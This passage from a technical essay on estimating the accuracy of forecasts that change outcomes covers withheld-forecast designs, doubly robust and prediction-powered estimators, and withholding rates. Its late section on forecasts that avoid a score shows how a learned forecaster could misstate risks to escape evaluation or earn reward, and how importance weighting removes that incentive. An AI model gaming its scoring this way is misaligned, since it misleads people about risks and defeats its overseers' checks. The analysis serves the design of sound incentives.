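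The method also can't estimate what would happen if a warning service published no forecast, because it only estimates outcomes under different published values. Publishing a forecast of zero isn't equivalent, because it reassures people, as the refitted pre-eclampsia score did. Operators would have to guess which forecast has the same effect as none.

Suppose people who see no forecast guess 2%, the average risk, and noise with a standard deviation of one percentage point is added to the forecasts for the riskiest tenth of cases. If each extra point of forecast lowers the risk by a quarter of a point, extending that line from a forecast of 10% down to 2% raises the estimated risk from 8% to the correct 10%. With 100,000 cases the standard error is about 0.7 points, compared with 0.95 points from the 1,000 withheld cases that the riskiest tenth supplies in a year at ε = 1%. But nearly all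 the noisy forecasts lie within two or three points of 10%, and the estimate depends on the line staying straight over all eight points. If people act the same way on every forecast above 5%, the noise doesn't affect outcomes, and the method returns 8%, the same wrong estimate as naive updating.

A review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes identification as an important obstacle to learning from observational data how forecasts affect outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) try only to detect whether forecasts affect outcomes at all. Their test gives different forecasts to different groups and compares the outcomes. They calculate how many cases the test needs and find settings where too few interventions are available to tell an effect from none. The hypothetical service has the same difficulty when ε is small.

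### Pooling the two samples

Operators can also use outcomes that followed shown forecasts without correcting the bias, because a small bias may do less damage than a lot of noise. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world with forecasts and learning from it, but also find that retraining on data distorted by forecasts can improve the guarantees on a model's error.

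Let *V*<sub>h</sub> be the variance of the event rate in the withheld set and *V*<sub>s</sub> the variance of the rate among shown cases. Let *b* be the difference that the forecasts make to the event rate. A pooled estimate gives the withheld rate a weight *w* and the shown rate a weight 1 − *w*. Its expected squared error is

*w*²*V*<sub>h</sub> + (1 − *w*)²(*V*<sub>s</sub> + *b*²).

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

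*w* = (*V*<sub>s</sub> + *b*²) / (*V*<sub>h</sub> + *V*<sub>s</sub> + *b*²),

and the squared error at this weight is *wV*<sub>h</sub>. If *b* is zero, the formula weights each sample almost exactly by its size. If *b* is large, it ignores the shown cases.

In the hypothetical service, *b* is 0.002. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the typical size of the error) for one year's estimate of the 2% event rate. The last column is for operators who have to estimate *b* themselves, and is calculated assuming normally distributed errors.

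| ε | Withheld cases alone | Best weight on withheld cases | Pooled, with *b* known | Pooled, with *b* estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00044 | 0.95 | 0.00043 | 0.00047 |
| 1% | 0.0014 | 0.67 | 0.00115 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 0.0044 | 0.17 | 0.0018 | 0.0033 |

With *b* known, pooling helps a great deal at ε = 0.1%, though mainly because the withheld cases alone give such a large error. The shown cases alone would have an error of 0.0020, less than half as large. The roughly 990,000 shown cases are worth as much as about 4,900 extra withheld cases, and a larger service would gain no more from its shown cases, because the bias doesn't shrink as the number of cases grows.

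The pooled estimate is also biased. At ε = 0.1%, it averages about 1.83% instead of 2%, which leads people to underestimate the risk. Averaging over several years won't remove this error because it is in the same direction every year.

### When the size of the bias is unknown

Operators who knew *b* exactly could add it to the shown rate and would hardly need the withheld set. The formula is useful when they know roughly how large the bias is, for instance from an earlier trial of the warnings. Without that knowledge, they have to estimate *b* from the gap between the withheld and shown rates, which contains all the noise of the withheld set. Adding the full gap to the shown rate gives back the withheld rate.

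Using the estimated gap in the formula for *w* works slightly better when the withheld set is very small. At ε = 1%, the gap is 0.002 with a standard error of 0.0014, and nearly all of the gain from pooling disappears. At 0.1%, pooling still reduces the error from 0.0044 to 0.0033, but the shown cases alone would do better. At 10%, pooling makes the estimate worse than using withheld cases alone, because the estimated gap is sometimes too small by chance and the formula then gives the shown cases too much weight. Pooling does the most harm when the bias is a few times the noise. At ε = 1%, a true bias of 0.0035 would make the error about 12% larger than without pooling.

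More refined methods face the same limit. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) proposes an estimator that uses the data to set the weight of the biased sample, and proves that its worst-case error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate. But it shows that confidence intervals can't adapt in this way without outside knowledge of how large the bias is. A service could therefore publish a pooled estimate, but it couldn't justify a narrower interval without an independent limit on the effect of its warnings. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) compares several such methods at realistic sample sizes. One of them always shrinks the estimated bias towards zero, and its error stays at its worst level however large the true bias becomes. The others return to the accuracy of the unbiased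 sample when the bias is very large.

The bias also varies across cases, which the overall rate does not show. In the example, nobody acts on the forecasts for the safest nine-tenths of cases, so the shown outcomes there are unbiased, and operators could use all of them if they knew this. In the riskiest tenth, the bias is two percentage points. Even with that bias known, pooling at ε = 1% reduces the error only from 0.95 to 0.86 points, and the 99,000 shown cases add as much information as about 225 withheld ones. Shown cases therefore help least where warnings change outcomes, which is also where accurate forecasts matter most.

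One way to get more from these outcomes is to assume that the effect of the warnings changes more slowly than the risk. After ten years at ε = 1%, operators would know the average effect to within about 0.0004. They could add it to each new year's shown rate to estimate the rate without warnings, with an error of about 0.0005, a third of the error from using that year's withheld cases alone. But if a new treatment doubled the effect of the warnings, the estimate would be wrong by 0.002.

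### Experiments with recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose songs, films or videos for their users, have a related problem. People mostly rate items the system shows them or items they choose themselves, so the ratings are a biased sample of their tastes. Some companies collect a small unbiased sample by showing items at random, which, according to *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), inevitably hurts users' experience and the platform's revenue.

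Chen, Dong and colleagues (*AutoDebias*, 2021) tested ways to combine the two kinds of data. Their larger public dataset, Yahoo!R3, has 15,400 users and 1,000 items. They trained on 311,704 ordinary ratings and 2,700 ratings of randomly assigned items, tuned on another 2,700 random ratings, and tested on 48,600 more. The smaller one, Coat, has 290 users and 300 items, with 6,960 ordinary and 232 random ratings for training and 4,176 for testing. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model ranks an item the user likes above one the user dislikes, so guessing scores 0.5. NDCG@5 measures the quality of the top five recommendations, with a perfect score of 1.

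| Training data or method | Yahoo!R3: AUC | Yahoo!R3: NDCG@5 | Coat: AUC | Coat: NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ratings only | 0.727 | 0.550 | 0.747 | 0.500 |
| Random ratings only | 0.573 | 0.449 | 0.580 | 0.358 |
| Both, simply pooled | 0.730 | 0.554 | 0.750 | 0.504 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.723 | 0.549 | 0.759 | 0.509 |
| AutoDebias | 0.741 | 0.645 | 0.766 | 0.522 |

The random ratings alone gave very poor results because there were too few of them, about one for every six users in Yahoo!R3. Simply pooling them with the ordinary ratings barely improved on using the ordinary ratings alone, since these outnumbered the random ones by more than 100 to 1 in Yahoo!R3 and 30 to 1 in Coat.

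AutoDebias instead uses the small set of random ratings to correct a recommender trained on the ordinary ones. It gives each ordinary rating an adjustable weight and fills in guessed ratings for the combinations of user and item that nobody rated, then adjusts the weights and guesses so that the resulting recommender does well on the random ratings. Similarly, a service with few withheld cases can recalibrate an old forecaster more reliably than it can fit a new one. On Yahoo!R3, most of the gain in NDCG@5 came from giving weight to the guessed ratings, which cover combinations that reweighting cannot reach. On Coat, this step slightly lowered the score.

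These gains may not carry over to warnings. Much of the bias in the ratings comes from which items people rated, and a song appeals to a user about equally whether or not the system recommended it. Inverse-probability weighting can therefore give ordinary ratings a weight above zero, and it helped on Coat. A warning, however, changes the outcome itself. Weights that depend on the outcome could in principle correct for this. In the riskiest tenth, counting each event among shown cases as 1.25 events and each non-event as 0.98 would turn the 8% rate back into 10%. But operators need the withheld set to learn the 10% and calculate those weights. Reweighting would therefore help only if the same correction applied to many groups of cases, so that a few withheld cases could measure it for all of them.

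*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system running on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Each time the platform builds a list of videos for a user, it has a small fixed chance of inserting one video, picked uniformly at random, at a random position. These insertions are permanent, unlike earlier experiments that lasted a few weeks, so the model can follow changes in taste. One network learns from the ordinary logs. A second network learns from the random insertions, uses what the first has learned about users and videos, and produces the final scores. During training, the system pulls the second network's internal representation towards the first's on any example where the first predicts better. Zhang and colleagues report that the system significantly improved long-term engagement and the diversity of users' interests in online experiments.

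A warning service could not copy this rule unchanged, because the examples include ordinary logged ones. A forecaster trained on cases where the forecast was shown would usually predict such cases better, because it has learned the effect of the warnings. The rule would then pull the other forecaster towards the error that withholding is meant to remove. Some of this influence is useful to Kuaishou, which wants to predict how people respond to its recommendations as well as their underlying tastes.

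Random exposure can also serve only as a check. *When Category Means Move* (2026) uses random insertions as a reference to check what can be inferred from recommendation logs about each category of content, and it separately reports the parts where overlap fails.

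## Can shown cases reduce the noise without adding bias?

Shown cases can reduce the noise in an estimate from withheld cases without biasing it, if operators use them only to build a model of the outcome and then correct that model on the withheld cases. The better the model predicts the outcome, the more the noise falls. For the hypothetical service's 2% event, withholding about 4% more cases would reduce the noise by the same amount.

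### Why the bias cancels

Operators first train a model *m*(*X*) on the plentiful shown outcomes, where *X* stands for the features recorded before the forecast. They average the model's predictions over all *N* cases. Then they take the *n* withheld cases, work out how far the model was off on average, and add that error:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *m*(*X*<sub>i</sub>) + (1/*n*) Σ<sub>withheld</sub> (*Y*<sub>i</sub> − *m*(*X*<sub>i</sub>)).

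In the hypothetical service, a model trained on shown outcomes predicts 8% for the riskiest tenth of cases and 1.1% for the rest, or 1.8% on average. The event rate among withheld cases is 2%, so the model's predictions there are 0.2 points too low on average. Adding 0.2 points to the 1.8% average gives the correct rate of 2%.

Any other model would also give 2% on average, even one that predicted 50% for everybody. Because the service withholds at random, the withheld cases have the same mix of features as all cases, apart from chance. The model's average prediction is therefore the same in both sums, and it cancels because it is added once and subtracted once.

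### How much noise remains

The average of *m* over *N* cases has variance Var(*m*)/*N*. The average error over ε*N* withheld cases has variance Var(*Y* − *m*)/(ε*N*). Together they give

variance ≈ Var(*m*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *m*)/(ε*N*).

The formula is approximate because the withheld cases count in both averages, but this makes little difference when ε is small. The first term is then tiny, so the variance is close to Var(*Y* − *m*)/(ε*N*), compared with Var(*Y*)/(ε*N*) for an estimate from the withheld cases alone.

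Let *R*² be the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, so that Var(*Y* − *m*) = (1 − *R*²)Var(*Y*). The withheld set then acts as if it were 1/(1 − *R*²) times as large, which is 1.1 times at an *R*² of 10%, twice at 50% and ten times at 90%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that predictions reduce the number of labelled cases a study needs by a fraction of about *R*². It also notes that, when estimating an average, no estimator can get a larger reduction from the same predictions in large samples.

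For the hypothetical service, Var(*Y*) is 0.0196 and Var(*Y* − *m*) is 0.0189, so *R*² is 3.4%. A year's 10,000 withheld cases then give the precision of about 10,360, and the standard error on the event rate falls from 0.140 to 0.138 percentage points. A model that knew the true risks would have an *R*² of only 3.6%, so the bias in *m* barely reduces the gain in precision. Pooling the two samples can lower the standard error further, to 0.115 points, but the resulting estimate is biased.

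The same method applies to any average, including the gap in Brier score between two forecasters. The benefit then depends on how well the model predicts the gap in each case, which can differ a lot from how well it predicts the outcome. For the comparison between a forecaster that identifies the riskiest tenth and a constant forecast of 2%, *R*² is about 1.5%, which would save about 55 of the 3,700 withheld cases.

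### Why rare events gain so little

An event either happens or doesn't, so a correct forecast of 10% still misses by 0.1 or 0.9. Suppose no case has a risk above *r*. The average squared risk is then at most *rp*, where *p* is the event rate, and this limits the model to

*R*² ≤ (*r* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

With an event rate of 2% and no risk above 10%, *R*² can't exceed 8%. For an *R*² of 50%, some cases would need a risk above 51%.

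Chen, Guo and Li give a formula for the *R*² of models that output only yes or no. For a model that flags half of the cases in which the event will happen and 5% of the others, *R*² is 25% if the event happens in half of all cases. If it happens in 2% of cases, only about one flag in six is right, and *R*² is 7%.

Early outcomes can reduce the noise much more. Suppose an early sign appears in 80% of the cases that will have the event and in 0.5% of the others. Even at an event rate of 2%, a model that uses this sign has an *R*² of about 61%, which would make the withheld set as precise as one 2.5 times as large.

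But the cancellation works only if the model's inputs have the same distribution in shown and withheld cases. They may not, because warnings may prevent the early sign as well as the event. If the sign becomes rarer among shown cases in step with the event, the estimate falls to 1.88%, and three-fifths of the bias from naive updating returns. In general, the share of the bias that returns equals *R*², so more of it returns when the sign is more informative.

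Operators can avoid this by using early outcomes from withheld cases only. Suppose the final outcome takes a year to arrive, and the service has 10,000 withheld cases with known final outcomes and 10,000 newer withheld cases with only early outcomes. The newer cases replace the shown cases in the formula and reduce the variance by 30%, as if the service had 14,300 complete cases, provided the link between early and final outcomes stays the same. This would help most with forecasts that take years to resolve.

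### One estimator, several names

Survey statisticians have long used this method, which they call the difference estimator, to combine a small survey with known facts about the whole population. Two later versions were developed for machine learning.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, used it for off-policy estimation, which is the problem that importance weighting addresses. Their doubly robust estimator gives each case the value

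*m*(*X*<sub>i</sub>) + *W*<sub>i</sub>(*Y*<sub>i</sub> − *m*(*X*<sub>i</sub>))/ε,

where *W*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a withheld case and 0 for a shown one, and averages these values over all cases. Setting *m* to zero gives the plain inverse-probability estimator. What they add is an analysis of what happens when the probabilities are also wrong. The bias is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the probability, so it vanishes if either is correct. A service that draws its own random numbers knows ε, so it is safe whatever the model. Suppose, though, that a software fault withheld 0.9% of forecasts instead of 1%. Plain weighting by 1/0.01 would then understate the event rate by 0.2 points, and the doubly robust estimate by only 0.02.

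In their largest test, Dudík and colleagues estimated how often people visited a web portal, using records of 3,854,689 users. They drew subsamples of about 400 to 190,000 users and kept each user's visit count with a probability that depended on the user's features. Over 100 repetitions, the doubly robust estimator reduced the typical error by 13.6% on average compared with plain weighting. Since most of the error was noise, this is about the reduction that a third more data would give.

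In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) consider instead a scientist with a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. They add confidence intervals that are valid for any model trained on other data, and extend the method from averages to medians and regression coefficients. To test it, they took datasets with known answers, hid most of the answers at random in each of 100 trials, and counted how many answers a researcher would need to reach a statistically significant conclusion.

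| Task | Labels needed with predictions | Labels needed without | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure and chemical modification | 316 | 799 | 60% |
| Share of galaxies with spiral arms | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Income | 177 | 282 | 37% |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 | 16% |
| Gene expression | 764 | 900 | 15% |

Savings were largest where the model identified something that already existed, such as the shape of a galaxy in a photograph. A warning service forecasts events that have not happened yet, so its savings should be closer to the bottom of the table or below it. Treating the predictions as true gave intervals that missed the right answer in every task.

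### Tuning, and its price

The basic estimator can increase the variance if the model is badly scaled. For example, suppose events occur in 2% of cases, and the yes-or-no model flags half of them and 5% of other cases. Counting each flag as a whole event would nearly triple the variance compared with ignoring the model. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a factor λ, estimated from the data as the covariance between outcome and prediction divided by the variance of the prediction, with a small adjustment for the two sample sizes. A useless model gets a λ near zero. In the example above, λ is about 0.16, so each flag counts as 0.16 of an event, and the variance is 7% lower than without the model.

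They describe the tuned method as always improving on the labelled data alone, but their proof is for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact variance for small samples and finds that estimating λ adds to it. If outcomes and predictions follow a normal distribution, the method helps only when their correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). With 10,000 withheld cases that is 0.01, which almost any model achieves. The riskiest 1% of the hypothetical service's cases supply only ten withheld cases a year at ε = 0.1%, so there the correlation must exceed 0.35, or an *R*² of 12.5%. These figures are rough because rare events are far from normally distributed.

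Mani and colleagues also show that using the same cases to choose λ and to compute the estimate biases the estimate and tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. One can remove the bias by choosing λ on one half of the withheld cases, applying it to the other half, swapping the halves and averaging the results. However, this raises the required correlation to 1/√(*n*/2 − 2).

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that when a model's predictions point the wrong way for some kinds of case, using only the predictions for the other kinds gains more than using them all. *Empirical Likelihood Meets Prediction-Powered Inference* (2025) matches the efficiency of the tuned method without a separate tuning step. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) extends prediction-powered inference to e-values, a measure of evidence that suits data arriving one case at a time. With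 e-values, operators can keep improving the model and the rule for collecting data during the analysis, which would help a warning service that retrains its model as it goes.

### Training a forecaster

The correction also works on a training loss. Operators first compute the forecaster's loss on withheld cases with the real outcomes. They then compute the loss with the model's predictions in place of outcomes, subtract its average over the withheld cases from its average over the shown cases, and add λ times the difference to the first loss. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (2024) describes the resulting loss, which is unbiased for any λ between 0 and 1.

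*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method for researchers who have no separate data for training *m*. The method trains the model on the labelled cases, with a form of debiasing, and was consistently more powerful than setting some of those cases aside for training. The hypothetical service needs it less because it can train *m* on its 990,000 shown cases.

Dudík and colleagues train on the doubly robust values. In the riskiest tenth at ε = 1%, a shown case gets 0.08, a withheld case with an event gets 92.08, and a withheld case without one gets −7.92. These values average to the true risk of 0.10, so a forecaster fitted to them by squared error learns to predict outcomes untouched by forecasts, using a million rows.

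The experiments used nine public classification datasets with between 214 and 20,000 examples. For each training example, the data showed only whether one randomly chosen answer was right. Over 30 random splits, the doubly robust values gave better classifiers than plain weighting on all nine datasets, with both learning algorithms tested. For one set of handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 64% to 9%. The gains in measuring a classifier's accuracy were much smaller on the same datasets, and the two methods were about equal for those digits.

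A warning service should not expect the same. The image of a digit almost determines the answer, so a model can fill in most of what the experimenters hid. The features of a case leave most of the outcome to chance. If the service forecasts a separate rate for each of its 50 groups, and the model gives every case in a group the same prediction, then the model's average over all cases in a group equals its average over the withheld ones. The two averages cancel, and the estimate is the rate among that group's withheld cases. Shown cases reduce the noise from which kinds of case the service happened to withhold, but not the noise in each group's outcomes. The model helps within a group only if it uses information that the grouping ignores, such as an early sign.

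### Self-normalised and clipped weights

If the chance of withholding varies, some withheld cases represent many more cases than others, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. Suppose the service withholds 0.1% of forecasts in the riskiest tenth and 1% elsewhere, so each withheld case has a weight of 1,000 in the riskiest tenth and 100 elsewhere. In a year, the service withholds about 100 forecasts in the riskiest tenth. About 10 of those cases have events, and those 10 events make up half of the estimated total.

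Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*. If the service happens to withhold too many high-weight cases, the sum also rises, which offsets part of the error. This adds a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows. In simulations, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) finds that self-normalisation reduces the error when some weights are very high, makes little difference in other settings, and slightly increases the error in some.

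Self-normalisation can also go wrong in training. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that a recommender system can raise its estimated score by choosing actions unlike those in the data, because this shrinks the sum of weights that the score is divided by. A forecaster trained on withheld cases can't raise its score this way, since its forecasts don't affect the weights.

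Clipping caps the weights at a maximum, which reduces the noise but undercounts the cases with the highest weights, here the most dangerous ones. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016) propose the SWITCH estimator in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*. It uses a model's prediction for cases whose weight would exceed a threshold and weights the rest as usual. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, in estimating the 2% event rate for services of three sizes that withhold at these unequal rates. The model is the one trained on shown outcomes.

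| Method | 100,000 forecasts | 1,000,000 forecasts | 10,000,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Self-normalised weights | 1.03 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Weights clipped at 500 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| SWITCH, with the model for the riskiest tenth | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Clipping helps the small service and hurts the larger ones, because its half-point bias stays the same as the noise shrinks. SWITCH does well up to a million forecasts, but only by estimating 8% for the riskiest tenth, which is the error that withholding is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues guard against this with a rule for choosing the threshold that assumes the model could be as wrong as possible wherever it replaces the data. Here that would mean a bias of ten points, so the rule would keep the weights.

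They tested SWITCH on ten public datasets, using samples of 100 cases or more and repeating each size 500 times. The version that combines it with doubly robust estimation did best overall, and some methods differed by several orders of magnitude. In some datasets the model alone was best in small samples, but the weighted methods overtook it as the sample grew, as in the table. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reaches a matching result for problems without features. It proves that a SWITCH estimator is optimal up to a constant factor and becomes plain importance weighting in large enough samples.

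### The limit for any estimator

Wang and colleagues also prove how well any off-policy estimator can do in the worst case, including one that uses every shown outcome. Let *w* be the importance weight, σ² the largest variance that outcomes can have for a given case, and *R*<sub>max</sub> the largest average outcome. If the features vary continuously, so that no two cases are exactly alike, and *N* is large enough, the expected squared error is at least

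(E[*w*²σ²] + E[*w*²*R*<sub>max</sub>²]) / (700*N*).

For a service with a single withholding probability, the average of *w*² is 1/ε, so the limit becomes (σ² + *R*<sub>max</sub>²)/(700ε*N*). It depends on the number of withheld cases. Shown cases do not lower it because, in the worst case, outcomes after a warning give no information about outcomes without one.

The constant 700 makes the limit too low to use for planning. For the hypothetical service at ε = 1%, it allows an error as low as 0.04 points, while the withheld cases give 0.14. The limit is still useful because it shows that the error can shrink no faster than 1/√(ε*N*), a rate that plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator already achieve up to a constant factor.

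The σ² term comes from chance in each outcome, while the *R*<sub>max</sub>² term comes from not knowing each case's risk. A model that learned the true risks would remove the *R*<sub>max</sub>² term. Wang and colleagues note that, in large samples, the lowest possible variance with such a model is the chance term plus a small term for variation in risk. For the hypothetical service, that gives a standard error of 0.1375 points. The biased model trained on shown cases gives 0.1376, so a better model of the same features would barely reduce the error.

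## Should every forecast have the same chance of being withheld?

Some forecasts do much more harm when hidden than others, so a service can often measure its overall accuracy with less harm by hiding those forecasts less often. It gives each group of cases its own withholding probability and weights each withheld case by one over that probability. The service then gets little data on the groups whose forecasts it rarely hides. This method can also reward wrong forecasts if the probability depends on the forecast itself.

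### The rule for unequal rates

Suppose group *g* has *N*<sub>g</sub> cases, its outcomes have standard deviation σ<sub>g</sub>, and withholding one forecast does harm *c*<sub>g</sub>. If the operators withhold a share ε<sub>g</sub> of each group, the total harm is Σ *N*<sub>g</sub>ε<sub>g</sub>*c*<sub>g</sub>, and the variance of the estimated event rate for all *N* cases is

(1/*N*²) Σ *N*<sub>g</sub>σ<sub>g</sub>²/ε<sub>g</sub>.

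Withholding one more case in a group reduces this sum by σ<sub>g</sub>²/ε<sub>g</sub>² and adds harm *c*<sub>g</sub>. If one group gave a larger reduction per unit of harm than another, the operators could shift some withholding to it and get the same precision with less harm. At the best rates, σ<sub>g</sub>²/(ε<sub>g</sub>²*c*<sub>g</sub>) is therefore the same in every group, which means that

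ε<sub>g</sub> is proportional to σ<sub>g</sub>/√*c*<sub>g</sub>.

Because of the square root, a hundredfold harm reduces the rate to a tenth.

Survey statisticians use the same rule, with the cost of one interview or measurement in place of the harm. An example in Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977) shows the effect of the spread σ. It estimates the total 1930 population of 64 large American cities, which was 19.6 million, from a sample of 24. The variance among the 16 largest cities is nearly ten times the variance among the other 48. Sampling the same share of both groups gives a standard error of 1.37 million. Sampling 12 cities from each group, or three-quarters of the largest and a quarter of the rest, reduces it to 1.04 million.

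### A hundredfold harm

Suppose that the event is a minor injury in 950,000 of the hypothetical service's cases and a death in the other 50,000, and that the operators count a death as equal to 100 minor injuries. Without a warning, the risk is 2% in both groups, and a warning prevents 0.002 events per case in both. The spread is therefore the same in both groups, and the rule sets the withholding rate for the fatal group at a tenth of the rate for the minor-injury group.

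| | 1% for everyone | 1% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld cases, minor injury | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Withheld cases, death | 500 | 50 |
| Preventable minor injuries a year | 19 | 19 |
| Preventable deaths a year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total harm, in minor injuries | 119 | 29 |
| Variance of the overall event rate | 1 | 1.45 |

Total harm falls by 76%, and the variance rises by 45%. Some of the reduction in harm comes from withholding fewer forecasts. To recover the original precision, the operators would raise both rates by 45%, to 1.45% and 0.145%. The harm would then be 42, still 65% less than with a uniform rate.

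The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², gives the same rise in variance. The formula comes from setting the variance of a weighted average, σ²Σ*w*²/(Σ*w*)², equal to that of an unweighted average, σ²/*n*, and solving for *n*. Here 9,500 cases have a weight of 100 and 50 have a weight of 1,000, so the 9,550 withheld cases are as informative as about 6,900 equally weighted ones. The 50 heavier cases make up 0.5% of the sample but contribute about a third of the variance.

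An effective sample size of 6,900 does not measure precision within the fatal group. The group's 50 withheld cases are expected to include one death a year, and there is a 36% chance that they include none. The standard error on the group's 2% risk is 2 percentage points.

### When the rule does not apply

The rule minimises harm for a given precision of the overall event rate, but a warning service also needs accurate forecasts in the fatal group, where a bad forecast does a hundred times as much damage. Suppose the risks in that group follow their own pattern, so the operators must learn them from the group's own cases. The cost function for the best uniform share then applies to the group separately. The hundredfold harm multiplies the damage from both withholding and inaccuracy, so it doesn't change the best share. If the forecasts break even at 100 training cases, as before, the best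 number to withhold is √(100 × 50,000), or about 2,200, which is 4.5% of the group. Withholding and inaccuracy would together cause about 9 deaths a year. With only 50 withheld cases, the forecasts would do more harm than having none.

Unequal rates therefore work for checking overall accuracy. They also work when the fatal group's risks follow the same pattern as everyone else's, because the larger group can then supply most of the training data.

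High risk alone is also a poor reason for a low withholding rate. If warnings prevent the same fraction of events in every group, the harm of withholding, *c*, is proportional to the risk *p*. The spread σ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so σ/√*c* is proportional to √(1 − *p*), which barely changes while events are rare. A group with a 10% risk should have a rate only about 5% lower than a group with a 1.1% risk. A much lower rate makes sense only if the event is worse or the warning prevents a larger fraction of events.

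Where nobody acts on the forecasts, *c* is zero and the formula gives an infinite rate. In such cases, *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) caps the probability at 1 and divides the rest of the sample among the other forecasts by the usual formula, in a derivation that assumes equal costs. In the safest nine-tenths of the original example, withholding every forecast gives the same data as using the outcomes of the forecasts that were shown.

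### Estimating the spread

Operators rarely know the spread in each group, so they have to estimate it. If they also correct a model's predictions on the withheld cases, the relevant spread is the model's typical error. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives a best rate proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error for that kind of case. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive a capped version for when a cheap automatic rater scores every answer and an expensive one checks a few. They find that varying the rate helps only if the cheap rater's errors are much larger on some answers than on others.

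A service could use the model's own uncertainty to decide which forecasts to withhold, but this fails when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives 50,000 cases a risk of 0.02% when their true risk is 10%, and correctly gives all other cases 2%. The service withholds 10,000 forecasts, with probabilities proportional to the spread of outcomes that the forecasts imply. Only about 53 of them come from the misjudged group, and the variance of the estimated overall event rate is 2.6 times what uniform sampling would give. If the service instead chose half of the withheld cases uniformly at random, the variance would be 14% above the uniform figure. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) also mixes in uniform sampling, to keep every probability above zero, and *Robust Sampling* describes how to adjust any initial rule so that it is never worse than uniform sampling.

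### Forecasts that avoid a score

If the chance of withholding depends on the forecast, the forecaster's answer affects whether it is scored. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, the oracle's expected reward is the chance of erasure times its expected score. A fixed chance does not affect which answer maximizes this reward, but if the chance ε(*o*) varies with the answer *o*, the expected reward is ε(*o*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*)], and the answer that maximizes it may be far from the truth.

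Suppose the service withholds forecasts of 5% or more at a rate of 0.1% and lower forecasts at 1%, and the forecaster's penalty is its total Brier score on withheld cases. For a case with a 2% risk, an honest forecast of 2% has an expected penalty of 1% × 0.0196, or 0.000196. A forecast of 5% raises the Brier score to 0.0205 but cuts the expected penalty to 0.0000205, about a tenth as much. The forecaster minimises its penalty by forecasting 5% for every case whose true risk is between about 0.03% and 5%. People would then get hundreds of thousands of false alarms.

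Rewarding the forecaster with one minus the Brier score reverses the problem. Each withheld case now adds to the total reward, so the forecaster gains by giving forecasts that the service withholds often. The forecaster would give a case with a 10% risk a forecast just under 5%.

Whether a real forecaster would do this depends on how it learns. Reinforcement learning that tries out different answers and adds up the rewards could learn to do it. A procedure that only follows the gradient of the score on withheld cases would not, because it treats the choice of cases as fixed.

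Dividing each score by the probability that applied to it solves the problem in expectation:

ε(*o*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*)]/ε(*o*) = E[*S*(*F*, *o*)].

The probability cancels, so the honest forecast is best again. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues proved the equivalent result for experts who forecast the effects of several possible actions. Only the chosen action has an outcome, so only its forecast gets a score.

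Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example in which a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to be profitable. The current forecasts are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind, and the company pays an expert for improving the forecast for the one it chooses. The expert agrees with the wind forecast but believes that solar's chance is really one-third. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind and pays nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect a score of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The expert therefore gains by lying, and the company makes the investment that the expert believes is worse.

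If the company chooses an action at random, gives every action a nonzero chance, and divides the score by the chosen action's chance, forecasters do best by reporting honestly. The 2011 work on decision markets also proves that no scoring rule can guarantee this if any action has zero chance, and that the worst-case payout grows without limit as an action's chance approaches zero.

The same correction makes a warning service's scores noisier. The average squared size of a weighted score is E[*S*²]/ε(*o*), which is ten times as large when the chance of withholding is 0.1% as when it is 1%. In the example, an event that follows a withheld forecast of 5% would have a weighted penalty of about 900, while the average penalty per forecast is about 0.02. Clipping the weights reduces the noise but brings back part of the incentive to misstate the risk. With weights capped at 500, a forecaster could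 halve its expected penalty on a case with a 4% risk by forecasting 5%.

The operators can more safely base the rates on something the forecaster can't change, such as the type of event or the output of an older model that no longer learns. They still need the weights for an unbiased overall estimate, but the forecaster can no longer affect its own weight.

### Importance-weighted active learning

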